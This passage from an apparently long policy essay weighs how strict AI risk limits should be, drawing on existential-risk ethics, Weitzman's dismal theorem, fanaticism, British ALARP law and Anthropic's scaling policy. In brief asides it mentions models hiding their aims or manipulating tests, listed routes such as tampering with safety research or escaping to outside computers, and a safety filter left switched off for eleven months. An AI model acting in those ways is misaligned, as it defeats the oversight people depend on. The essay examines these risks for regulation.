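This argument has some merit. People have predicted many disasters that didn't happen, so a regulator should start with a low probability for a newly proposed one, and weak evidence should move that estimate only a little. Suppose the regulator starts at 0.1% and hears an argument that is twice as likely to sound convincing if the danger is real as if it isn't. The regulator's estimate should rise to about 0.2%, even if the person making the argument believes the probability is 20%.

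But this reasoning supports only a lower estimate of the probability. A regulator who also sets k below 1 because the evidence is weak counts the same weakness twice. The low estimate may be enough to permit the activity, or the severity may be so great that even 0.2% is far above the limit.

Leniency also gives companies a reason to avoid learning how risky their models are. Suppose the limit is 1%, and a company's model is equally likely to pose a risk of 0.1% or 1.9%. With k at 1, the mean of 1% just meets the limit, so the company can release the model without further testing. A decisive test would have a 50% chance of forcing it to cancel the release. A company that cared only about the release would skip the test, and setting k below 1 for poorly understood risks would make skipping it even safer for the company.

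With any k above 1, the untested model fails, and the company has to run the test to have a chance of releasing it. This is a practical reason for a slightly stricter limit on ambiguous risks, and it doesn't depend on ambiguity aversion. The argument applies only if an informative test exists, and k should return to 1 once the company has run the test. A regulator with enough authority could instead require the test and keep k at 1.

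In February 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held a workshop on risk thresholds at the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to the workshop's summary, some participants warned against applying the same standard to every domain when the evidence differs, since cybercrime is an established problem and the risks of autonomous AI are newer. The summary doesn't specify which domain should have the stricter standard. Some participants also disputed that AI was too new for numerical limits, because the nuclear industry was still new when people began discussing such limits for it.

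The warning makes most sense as advice about evidence. A regulator can allow the same expected harm from cyberattacks and from loss of control but ask for different kinds of evidence. For cyberattacks, a company could compare its model's abilities with records of past attacks. For loss of control, it would have to rely more on tests designed to catch a model that is hiding something, and on reviewers who can inspect the raw results. If that evidence left a wide range of probabilities, the regulator would compare the mean with the limit. The highest plausible values would raise that mean without any change in k.

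## Does the lack of an upper bound on loss-of-control harm justify the strictest limit?

A probability can't exceed 1, but the severity of a disaster may have no maximum. People raise this point most often about loss of control. If AI systems killed everyone or took power permanently, they would also destroy every good future that people might have had. Some people conclude that no finite number can measure such a loss, so loss of control should have the strictest limit, however unlikely it is.

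### Counting future generations

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the surviving 1% could rebuild. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* points out that, on this view, nearly all of a global catastrophe's severity comes from its effects on the long-term future.

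In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many future lives would be lost if humanity went extinct. If the Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lived about 100 years, there would be 10^16 future lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose most of their potential, such as living under an AI system they can never remove.

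In the three-domain example, a loss of control would kill the 8 billion people alive today, so the tolerated yearly probability was 1 in 80 million. If the regulator also counts 10^15 future lives, a tenth of Bostrom's figure, and keeps T at 100 expected deaths a year, the tolerated probability falls to 1 in 10 trillion.

This limit is 125,000 times lower, but k is still 1 because severity, H, already includes the future lives. Raising k to account for them would count them twice. A regulator who accepted the estimate of 10^15 lives but kept the limit at 1 in 80 million would be setting k at 0.000008.

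Nobody could demonstrate that a risk is as low as 1 in 10 trillion, because any argument for such a figure might contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in 2010 about calculations showing that particle accelerators were safe. Suppose a safety analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong, and the yearly chance of disaster in that case is 1 in 10,000. The analysis then can't support a figure below 1 in 10 million, which is a million times the limit. In practice, the limit would ban any AI system that could conceivably escape control.

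Raising T doesn't solve this problem. If the regulator multiplied T by a million, the limit on loss of control would rise to 1 in 10 million a year, but the limit on cyberattacks that each kill 1,000 people would rise to 100,000 a year. So a regulator who counts distant generations in full must either set a limit on extinction that nobody can show they have met or set limits on smaller disasters that protect hardly anyone.

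### Which future lives count?

The result depends on how long humanity would otherwise survive and on whether preventing someone's existence harms anyone. The table shows what the equal rule tolerates under different assumptions.

| What the regulator counts | Severity (H), in lives | Tolerated yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 1 in 80 million |
| Future people, if each century carries a 20% risk of extinction | 200 billion | 1 in 2 billion |
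| 10^15 future people, each counted at a fifth of a life | 2 × 10^14 | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 10^15 future people, counted in full | 10^15 | 1 in 10 trillion |
| Bostrom's estimate that includes space settlement and digital minds | 10^52 | 1 in 10^50 |

The second row comes from a simple model on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog. If the risk of extinction stays high in every century, humanity will probably not last much longer even if it survives this one, so preventing extinction now is worth less. In the model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v/r, where v is the value of one century and r is the risk per century. If r is 20%, removing the whole risk is worth five centuries, so extinction itself would be a loss of 25 centuries (five divided by 20%). At 8 billion lives per century, that is 200 billion lives.

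Someone who thinks humanity faces grave dangers in every century should therefore put a lower value on the future than an optimist does. Bostrom's much larger estimates hold only if the danger falls sharply at some point and stays low.

The third row reflects a dispute in population ethics. On the total view, adding a person with a good life makes the world better by the full value of that life, so the harm of extinction includes the value of all the lives that would have followed. In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) objects that this view would let a government sacrifice almost all of everyone's wellbeing for a large enough population. He prefers critical-level utilitarianism, in which a new life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds a fixed level. If a typical future life had a wellbeing of 10 and the critical level were 8, each life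 would count for a fifth as much as on the total view.

Other views reduce the number much further. On the average view, only the average wellbeing of the people who exist matters, so the harm of extinction doesn't grow with how many people might have lived. Some philosophers hold that people who never exist lose nothing, in which case the regulator would again use the number in the first row.

Population ethics can affect policy even when extinction is unlikely. *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (Méjean et al.) uses a climate model in which bad policy could cause human extinction. The risk of extinction influenced the choice of policy more than ordinary climate damage did. A regulator can't avoid population ethics by declining to estimate H, because any limit on extinction risk implies a position on it.

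### The dismal theorem

All the figures in the table are finite. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008), the economist Martin Weitzman described conditions under which expected harm is infinite even though every possible outcome does only finite harm. He called this result the dismal theorem. His main example was global warming, but he listed "runaway computer systems", pandemics and biotechnology among the other candidates.

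The theorem depends on fat tails. In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme outcomes become less likely as they get worse, but only slowly. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares two distributions that both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C of warming. The thin-tailed one gives a 0.0045% chance of more than 20°C, while the fat-tailed one gives a 1.7% chance, almost 400 times as high.

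Weitzman argues that fat tails arise whenever people have to learn from limited evidence. Suppose future economic growth follows a bell curve, which has thin tails, but nobody knows how wide the curve is. An economist has to estimate the width from past data and allow for the chance that the true width is much greater than the estimate. Averaging over the possible widths produces a curve with fat tails. More data makes the tails thinner, but no finite amount makes them thin, because extreme events are too rare to observe.

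Weitzman's argument also relies on a utility function with no lower bound. The function belongs to the same family as in the discussion of learning, where γ measures risk aversion. If γ is 2 and present consumption is set to 1, the utility of consumption c is −1/c. Utility is therefore −100 when consumption falls to a hundredth of its present level, and −1,000 when it falls to a thousandth. The value of a small increase in consumption rises even faster, as 1/c², so the same increase is worth a million times as much at a thousandth of present consumption as it is at the present level.

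Weitzman then multiplies the value of an extra unit of consumption by the probability of each outcome and adds up the results. A collapse of size x cuts consumption to e^(−x) of its present level. With fat tails, the probability falls as a power of x, such as 1/x^10, while the value of an extra unit rises exponentially, as e^(2x). When x goes from 20 to 40, the probability falls about a thousandfold and the value rises by a factor of about 10^17. The total therefore grows without limit as Weitzman includes worse collapses. People should apparently give up almost everything they have to pass a little more consumption safely to the future.

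The theorem is also strange because most of its infinite total comes from collapses that are supposedly far worse than the one at x = 20, where the steps to 40 begin. At that point, people are left with about two-billionths of what they consume now, so they would already have starved.

Weitzman recognises this problem and adds a floor based on how much people would pay to avoid death. Let λ be the value that people put on survival, as a multiple of a year's consumption. Studies of the risks that individuals accept suggest a λ of about 100. Weitzman thinks the figure for a whole civilisation should be much higher, but he doesn't know how much. If γ is 2 and a catastrophe has probability q, his utility function implies that people should pay this share of their consumption to prevent it:

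share = qλ / (1 + qλ)

For a catastrophe with a 0.5% probability, the share is 33% if λ is 100, 83% if λ is 1,000, and 98% if λ is 10,000. The answer is no longer infinite, but it depends heavily on λ, which nobody knows how to choose. Weitzman considers this dependence the real lesson of the theorem. He later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details (Weitzman 2011).

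The theorem can also weaken the argument that ambiguous risks need stricter limits. Weitzman observes that people who maximize expected utility are already very averse to uncertainty about catastrophes, even if they have no separate dislike of ambiguity. A regulator whose estimate already includes the fat tail therefore has less reason to raise k for the same uncertainty.

### What the critics accept

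Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects to what a utility function without a floor would require. Suppose people could pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might hit the Earth. Weitzman's original function implies they should pay even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000. But real societies tolerate small chances of ruin when removing them is prohibitively expensive.

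Nordhaus also points out that the theorem doesn't compare policies. If nothing could prevent the very worst collapses, they would be equally likely under every policy and shouldn't affect the choice. An AI regulator therefore needs to know how much a limit would reduce the risk, as well as how bad the disaster could be.

A regulator could adapt Nordhaus's example of building near a fault line to check whether extreme outcomes are distorting a decision. Planners who consider only earthquakes likely to happen at least once a century might ban building within 100 metres of the fault. They could then include rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the distance soon stops changing, they have found a sensible rule. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the analysis has no best answer. A limit on loss of control that falls a thousandfold every time someone imagines a larger future has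 the same problem.

To find out how fat the tail is, Nordhaus looked at the economies of 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Declines of more than 50% were surprisingly common, at 1.1% of the periods studied, but the worst cases were too rare to produce an infinite expected loss. He calculated that the expected loss would be infinite only with a risk aversion of at least 4, compared with Weitzman's 2. We can learn little about AI from these data, because a country in collapse can still get food and help from its neighbours, which wouldn't be possible if people everywhere lost control of AI.

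Pindyck shows that a cap on the value of an extra unit of consumption makes the expected loss finite, whatever the shape of the tail. If the cap is low enough, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, because it gives moderate damage a higher probability. In Pindyck's example, this happens when the value reaches its cap at any level of warming below nearly 10°C. Fat tails alone therefore don't determine how strict a policy should be.

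According to Millner, only the objection to the utility function succeeds. The theorem can be extended to cover choices between policies, which Nordhaus complained it left out. Physics may rule out unlimited warming within a given time, but consumption could still fall to zero at some finite temperature. If γ is at least 1 and utility has no lower bound, any chance of that, however small, makes the expected loss infinite. This version of the argument fits loss of control well because it requires only some chance of extinction, whatever the shape of the tail.

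Millner adds that once utility has a floor, outcomes with sufficiently small probabilities no longer affect which policy is best. But how small they must be depends on where the floor is. If extinction would mean losing 10^15 lives, even a 1 in 10 trillion chance of it is an expected loss of 100 lives, which is the regulator's whole allowance. Millner accepts that the choice of floor is an ethical question that can't be settled mathematically. He also shows that a society's loss can be infinite even when every individual's is finite, if a tiny minority of extremely risk-averse people dominates the total.

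### Fanaticism

If the stakes can grow without limit, a regulator who simply multiplies the table's figures by their probabilities must also accept what philosophers call fanaticism. This is the view that any guaranteed benefit, however large, is worth giving up for a tiny chance of a big enough one. Someone could then demand any sacrifice by describing a large enough future and insisting that its probability isn't zero.

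Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. Suppose one programme is certain to save 1,000 people, and another has a 99% chance of saving 10,000. The second seems better. A third would save ten times as many people as the second, with 99% of the second's chance of success, and it seems better still. After 1,000 such steps, the chance of success is about 1 in 23,000, and the number of people who could be saved is more than a thousand digits long. Someone who prefers each programme to the one before it should prefer the last to the first, and so give up the certainty of saving 1,000 people for a programme that will almost certainly fail.

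Beckstead and Thomas prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of risky choices has one of three unattractive properties. A reckless theory accepts the last programme. A timid theory rejects some step, and so permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory ranks each programme above the one before it but denies that the last is better than the first. Francis explains in *Summary* that people reject both timidity and recklessness in ordinary life. It would be timid to run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shop, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a violent loan shark because you might win the lottery tomorrow.

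The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts the reckless option in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). Wilkinson imagines a donor who can spend $2,000 either to save one life for certain by preventing malaria or to fund speculative physics research with a minuscule chance of making an astronomical number of good lives possible. Wilkinson argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse, even though choosing the research sounds absurd. One alternative puts a ceiling on total value, so that each additional good life adds less than the one before. The value of saving people today would then depend on how many good lives there have already been, and the donor might need to study the population of ancient Egypt before choosing a charity.

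A regulator could still accept a ceiling on the loss as the least bad option. If extinction could never count as more than a trillion lives lost, the tolerated probability would be 1 in 10 billion a year, however large a future anyone described. But the ceiling would then determine the limit, and the argument for having a ceiling doesn't show how high it should be.

Other people would ignore probabilities below some threshold, but they disagree about where to set it. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how people divide it up. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, which is far above Buffon's threshold. But that is only about 1 in 20,000 per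 year, so a regulator who applied Buffon's threshold one year at a time would ignore the risk.

### The probabilities aren't tiny

The debate about fanaticism matters less for AI than you might expect from such large numbers. A yearly chance of 1 in 20,000 of killing the 8 billion people alive today amounts to about 390,000 expected deaths a year. That is almost 4,000 times the 100 the regulator in the example tolerates, even without counting future people. The estimate also covers risks other than loss of control, but even a hundredth of it would be far above the limit.

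Pindyck similarly argues that if people can reduce a significant chance of a near-existential climate disaster, they should do so, and that they don't need to settle a debate about utility functions first.

Tiny probabilities do appear when a regulator considers one decision at a time. One extra safety test might lower the chance of extinction by only 1 in a billion. That would still save eight lives in expectation among people alive today, and a thousand similar tests would save thousands. Paying for such a test is more like buying a seat belt than betting on Wilkinson's physics research, because the overall danger is large enough for small reductions to add up.

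### Extinction by other routes

Like loss of control, an engineered pathogen might conceivably kill everyone. The three-domain example gave a biological attack a severity of 10 million deaths. If 1 in 10,000 such attacks caused extinction, with the loss of 10^15 future lives, the expected deaths from each attack would rise by 10^11, and the tolerated probability of an attack would fall from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion a year. Extinction would then account for more than 99.99% of the severity of biological weapons as well.

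Under the equal rule, the tolerated probability of extinction is the same whatever causes it, because the loss is the same. Loss of control gets a stricter limit than a biological attack only because it is more likely to kill everyone once it happens. People on remote islands might survive a pandemic, but a hostile AI system could look for them. A regulator should include that difference when estimating how often each kind of disaster would lead to extinction.

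If H were infinite, the tolerated probability would be zero in every domain. A cyberattack, for example, has some chance of starting a nuclear war that kills everyone, so its expected harm would be infinite too. A ban on AI would also exceed the limit, since there is some chance that the banned systems would have stopped a fatal pandemic. The rule would forbid every option, so a regulator couldn't use it to decide which domain to limit most strictly.

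Unlike a pathogen, an AI system could govern the people it leaves alive, and their future might be worse than extinction. If the system forced 10^15 future people to live lives as bad as the lost lives would have been good, the total harm would be twice that of extinction. This could justify halving the tolerated probability for that outcome. The harm could also be smaller than the table suggests if the AI systems that replaced people had worthwhile lives of their own, since some of the value of the future would survive.

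AI may also lower other extinction risks, for example by helping researchers detect new pathogens and design vaccines. Suppose releasing a system adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction through loss of control but removes a 2 in 1,000 chance of extinction through disease. The release makes extinction less likely overall, and it reduces expected harm whether H is 8 billion lives or 10^52, because H multiplies both probabilities. A strict limit that counted only the risk from loss of control would block the release and leave people in more danger.

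A company that wants to release a model has a reason to exaggerate this benefit, and people could often get the same benefit later from a safer system. In the forecasting tournament, the specialists' median estimate of the chance that engineered pathogens would cause human extinction by 2100 was 1%, or roughly 0.13% per decade. Even if AI could remove that risk completely, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from loss of control by more than 0.13 percentage points. With the superforecasters' estimate of 0.01%, a reduction of more than 0.0013 percentage points would be enough.

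### Cost-benefit analysis without infinite stakes

Several economists and philosophers have asked how much people should pay to prevent an AI catastrophe if only people alive today count. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply the cost-benefit analysis that the US government already uses for road safety and pollution. They propose measures against AI catastrophe, pandemics and nuclear war that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They estimate these would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

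If the catastrophe would kill all 330 million Americans, a reduction of that size would save 330,000 American lives in expectation, at about $1.2 million each. US agencies routinely value preventing a death at more than $10 million. The measures would therefore be worth their cost even if they were only about an eighth as effective as Shulman and Thornley think, and even if Americans put no value on foreigners or future generations.

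Shulman and Thornley also argue that a democratic government shouldn't base its policy on the full value of the distant future. Such a policy could require enormous sacrifices from present citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters wouldn't accept it. Governments could still spend somewhat more than the standard analysis recommends, because many citizens care about their descendants and would pay something to protect them.

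The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). If preventing a death is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American produces in a year. If that risk were spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to remove it could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if we place no value on future generations.

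The money for reducing AI risk also has to cover other dangers. Pindyck imagines 12 possible catastrophes, each of which people would pay 10% of GDP to avoid if it were the only one. Paying that much for all 12 would take 120% of GDP, so people have to pay less for each. Arguing that the stakes are unlimited doesn't help them decide how to divide the money, because advocates of every cause could argue the same.

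Benefits can make even a large risk of extinction look acceptable. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones considers an AI technology that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. How long people should use it depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, they should use it for about 40 years, which carries a one-third chance of extinction and makes them about 55 times richer if they survive. If γ is 2, they should stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4%.

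Both figures are far higher than 1 in 80 million a year, even though Jones and the regulator in the example count the same people. The difference comes from the benefits, which the equal rule leaves out. Jones's result also assumes that people must accept the risk to get the growth. If a few years of safety research could remove most of the danger, people could have nearly all of the same benefits later, and the case for accepting even a 4% risk would be much weaker. Counting future generations would weaken it further, since they would lose everything if humanity went extinct but very little from a short delay.

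## Should limits depend on how easily a risk can be reduced?

British safety law sets a limit above which risk is intolerable, and has a separate rule for how far below that limit a company must reduce the risk. Some people would instead make the limit itself depend on how easily a risk can be reduced, because a year of safety research might remove most of the danger in one domain and hardly any in another. A company would then face a strict limit where good safeguards exist and a laxer one where nobody knows how to build them.

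### As low as reasonably practicable

According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, the British regulator set out three regions of risk in a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. A risk above an upper limit is unacceptable, and one below a much lower level is broadly acceptable. Between the two, a company may carry on only if it has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

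The legal test for ALARP comes from a 1949 case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The Court of Appeal ruled that an owner must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a safety measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* contrasts this with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which recommends a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs. Under ALARP, a company must adopt the measure unless the costs are far greater than the benefits. It would clearly not have to spend £1 million to prevent five bruised knees, but it clearly would to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

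Inspectors make this more precise by taking a measure's cost per death prevented and dividing it by HSE's standard value of about £1 million. The HSE guide *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* tells them that a company must adopt a measure with a ratio of 1, and perhaps 2, even if the risk is already close to broadly acceptable. When the risk is at the upper limit, the company can refuse only if the ratio is at least 10, so it might have to pay about £10 million to prevent one expected death. HSE (2025) is reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but doesn't intend to change the framework's principles.

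A ratio of 10 makes the company spend more on safety but, unlike a k of 10, it doesn't move the limit. A chemical plant whose risk is above the upper limit can't stay open just because it has already bought every available safety measure.

Some pollution laws base their limits on what the best available technology can achieve, but HSE doesn't automatically require the best controls. If a few employers adopt an unusually high standard, others don't have to match it. An old factory may not need the equipment that HSE would demand in a new one. HSE does expect companies to use new technology unless they can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate.

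British limits on workplace chemicals nevertheless came close to a technology standard in some cases. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) describes substances for which scientists might identify a safe exposure level that employers couldn't practicably meet. Regulators then based the limit on what good workplace practice could achieve, so workers could legally breathe more than the safe level because the substance was hard to control.

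If AI limits depended on how easily a risk can be reduced, they would be strict for known biological weapons, where companies have working filters, and lax for loss of control, where the methods are much less mature. The most severe risk could therefore end up with the laxest limit.

### Two domains and $10 million

Suppose biological weapons and loss of control each carry 100 expected deaths a year. Spending $10 million a year on better filters would prevent 50 of the expected deaths from biological weapons. Spending the same amount on alignment research, which is meant to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, would prevent 1 of the expected deaths from loss of control.

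| Yearly spending | Biological weapons | Loss of control | Total expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| $10 million on alignment | 100 | 99 | 199 |
| $10 million on filters | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| $10 million on each | 50 | 99 | 149 |

A government with only $10 million should buy the filters, which prevent a death for every $200,000 spent, while reducing the risk of loss of control costs $10 million per death prevented. The domains would then carry unequal risks, but keeping them equal would be worse. Refusing the filters for the sake of equality would lead to an expected 50 more deaths each year. Buying them and then cutting expected deaths from loss of control to 50 a year as well would cost another $500 million a year, assuming the cost per death prevented stayed the same.

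Filters will probably become less cost-effective as the government buys more of them, since it will choose the best ones first. It should keep paying for whatever prevents the most deaths per dollar, and divide its money between the domains once the next dollar would prevent as many deaths in either. A regulator responsible for one domain can't make that comparison alone. HSE says it can't consider whether the National Health Service would make better use of money spent on railway safety, because that is a question for the government.

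The filters should come first, but the government should still pay for the alignment research. US agencies value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so the research is worth its cost even in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and ALARP clearly requires it. The estimate could easily be wrong, since HSE warns that even for industrial accidents, estimated frequencies may be off by a factor of ten or more. When the uncertainty is large or the worst case is grave, HSE expects companies to adopt measures that look reasonable at first sight.

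After the government has paid for both, 99 expected deaths from loss of control remain. That number depends on what safety measures cost and how well they work, so it doesn't show that 99 deaths are tolerable. If people should tolerate at most 60 expected deaths in any domain, loss of control is still far over the limit, and biological weapons are under it.

Suppose the limit in each domain is 100. The regulator could cut the biological limit to 50, a k of 2, because filters have made that easy to reach. But ALARP already requires the filters, so the stricter limit would usually add nothing. It could also go out of date, because if a new filter could cheaply prevent another 30 deaths next year, ALARP would require it and the limit of 50 would not. Cheap safeguards are therefore usually a reason to spend more on reducing the risk while leaving k at 1.

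A stricter limit can still be useful if a regulator can measure a company's results but can't tell what else the company could afford to do. Setting the limit at the level the company has already reached prevents its results from getting worse. Nobody can count AI catastrophes precisely enough to set such a limit on them, but a regulator could hold a company to the share of harmful requests its filters already block.

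Ease of reduction also matters when a regulator divides a fixed total between domains. Suppose the total may not exceed 150 deaths. Under the equal rule, the limit is 75 for each domain, and removing 25 deaths from each would cost $5 million for biology and $250 million for loss of control. Limits of 50 for biology and 100 for loss of control would allow the same total for only $10 million. That makes k 1.5 for biology and 0.75 for loss of control, so biology gets a stricter limit because its risk is easier to reduce, and loss of control gets a looser one. This is reasonable only if 100 deaths in one domain would be tolerable. A single combined limit, like the FAA's for rocket launches, would achieve the same result without fixing k in advance.

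### Filters and alignment

Companies can test a filter fairly directly by paying people to try to get dangerous biological help past it, counting how often they succeed, and retraining it on the successful attempts. The choice of testers matters a great deal. Thezvi notes that in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the UK AI Security Institute seemed much better than the company's other sources at finding new ways past the filters.

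Alignment is harder to test, since a model may hide its aims. Anthropic lists several kinds of evidence a developer could use, such as reviews of code the model writes, monitoring of its behaviour inside the company and tests of its tendency to deceive. Anthropic says the case for a model's safety may at first rest mostly on the model being incapable of serious sabotage. That argument gets weaker as models improve, and a developer can't fix it by retraining, as it can with a filter.

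Anthropic's August argument that the risk was low also relied on a list of eight routes to catastrophe, including tampering with safety research and escaping to outside computers. The blogger Thezvi objects that a company can prepare for eight dangers it has thought of and still be unprepared for a ninth. Thezvi is more willing to accept such lists for biological weapons, where an attacker must follow a more fixed set of steps.

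These differences explain why $10 million might prevent far fewer deaths in one domain than in the other. But research funding can also change how much later spending achieves. Suppose the $10 million for alignment has a 5% chance of producing a method that prevents 60 deaths a year for ten years. That would prevent 30 deaths in expectation, in addition to the 1 the money prevents immediately. The filters still look better in this example, but by a much smaller margin. If a government considered only this year's results, it would spend too little on the domain it understands least.

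### Eleven months without filters

A safeguard reduces risk only while it is running. Anthropic's biological filters had a gap on its contractors' platforms from May 2025, when the company first released models with those filters, until April 2026. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the filters and the logging, so the people who review suspicious exchanges never saw these. Anthropic had relied on outside vendors to vet contractors, and many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers that the filters were meant to stop. The company acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got hired.

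After finding the gap, Anthropic used one of its models to review everything the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people tried to make the models misbehave. Staff read the other 62 and 30 of the exercises, chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

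Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. That is plausible, since most of the conversations were short, but the company also concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about. In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block biological requests.

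The effect of such a gap depends on whether attackers know about it. Suppose a filter stops 95% of dangerous requests, but 2% of dangerous requests happen to go through a channel with no filter. The gap raises the share of dangerous requests that succeed from 5% to about 7%. If attackers knew about the channel, they would all use it, and the filter would stop nothing. Thezvi says that if someone claimed to have beaten Anthropic's filters, there would be a good chance that they had found a way around them rather than a clever way through.

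A stricter biological limit wouldn't have prevented this. Anthropic believed its filters were running, so it would probably have believed it met the stricter limit too. Regular checks for traffic that bypassed the filters would have been more useful, and probably cheap enough for ALARP to require them. A regulator should also base its risk estimates on the safeguards a company actually has in operation, and include the chance that some have failed unnoticed.

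### A limit that nobody can meet

Even when nobody knows how to make the risk from an AI system low enough, a company can meet any limit on the risk it creates itself by not building or releasing the system. Doing so means losing the system's benefits. HSE points out that people can eliminate the risk from an activity only by stopping it, and its framework requires regulators to consider a ban when the benefits can't justify the risks.

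Those benefits are a better reason for a laxer limit than the difficulty of meeting a strict one. Suppose an AI system would cause 99 expected deaths a year, and its developer can't reduce that number. People might accept the system if it would prevent 1,000 deaths from disease, but probably not if it would only make advertising more profitable, even though the risk is equally hard to reduce in both cases.

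A limit that amounts to a ban should be described as one, so that people can debate the lost benefits openly. The difficulty of reducing a risk might justify delaying a limit on systems already in use, as when HSE doesn't make an old factory install all the equipment required in a new one. It is a weaker reason for delay with a new AI system, because nobody depends on it yet.

### Anthropic's two sets of standards

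According to GovAI, Anthropic once committed in its safety policy to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level of ability before the required safeguards were ready. A footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards.

Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. It separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company reasoned that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if only the careful companies stopped, the least careful would set the pace of development. The July version keeps this division. The table shows whether Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation at each of its thresholds.

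| Threshold | Does Anthropic expect to meet its recommendation? | What it says about the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Yes | It can't give guarantees against attackers who keep adapting |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Yes | Models may become able to detect and manipulate tests |
| New chemical and biological weapons | It doesn't say | Developers would probably need security against very well-resourced attackers |
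| Automated research | It expects only to lead the industry in reducing risk | It can't guarantee the safety of such advanced AI alone |

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi infers that Anthropic presumably doesn't expect to meet a recommendation unless it says it does. On this reading, the company's promises are mostly firmest where it already has safeguards and weakest where the necessary safeguards would be hardest to build.

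Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has defended the change by arguing that safety goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, like the old policy's goal of making models hard to trick into helping with weapons. That goal got many departments to cooperate on a problem they might otherwise have neglected. But Karnofsky thinks Anthropic couldn't have met the goal of protecting models from theft by governments in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting its models so heavily that the effect would have been similar.

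Karnofsky also says that the old policy distorted the company's judgement. If Anthropic admitted that a model had crossed a high threshold, it might have had to stop work, so its staff were under great pressure to find that the model hadn't crossed it. Karnofsky doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

This is a good argument about targets. "Ambitious but achievable" is similar to "reasonably practicable", and a company should choose its next safety project partly by what it can accomplish. But the argument doesn't show how much risk is tolerable. The old policy used the same safeguards as both a target and a limit. The new one gives Anthropic more realistic targets, but leaves the limit in recommendations that the company hasn't promised to follow.

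The incentive to underestimate risk is also a reason to have someone else enforce the limit. Anthropic still decides whether its own argument for safety is strong enough, and thezvi objects that the policy has no mechanism for blocking a release. Thezvi also points out that Anthropic presents its recommendations as what keeping the world safe would take, so anything less is inadequate by its own account.

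GovAI's reviewers disliked the change at first and became more positive as they studied it. They thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that the company would pause, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They suggested that the company could still promise minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals. Such promises would suit a domain where a company knows how much effort it can make but not how much that effort will reduce the risk.

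### If rivals go ahead

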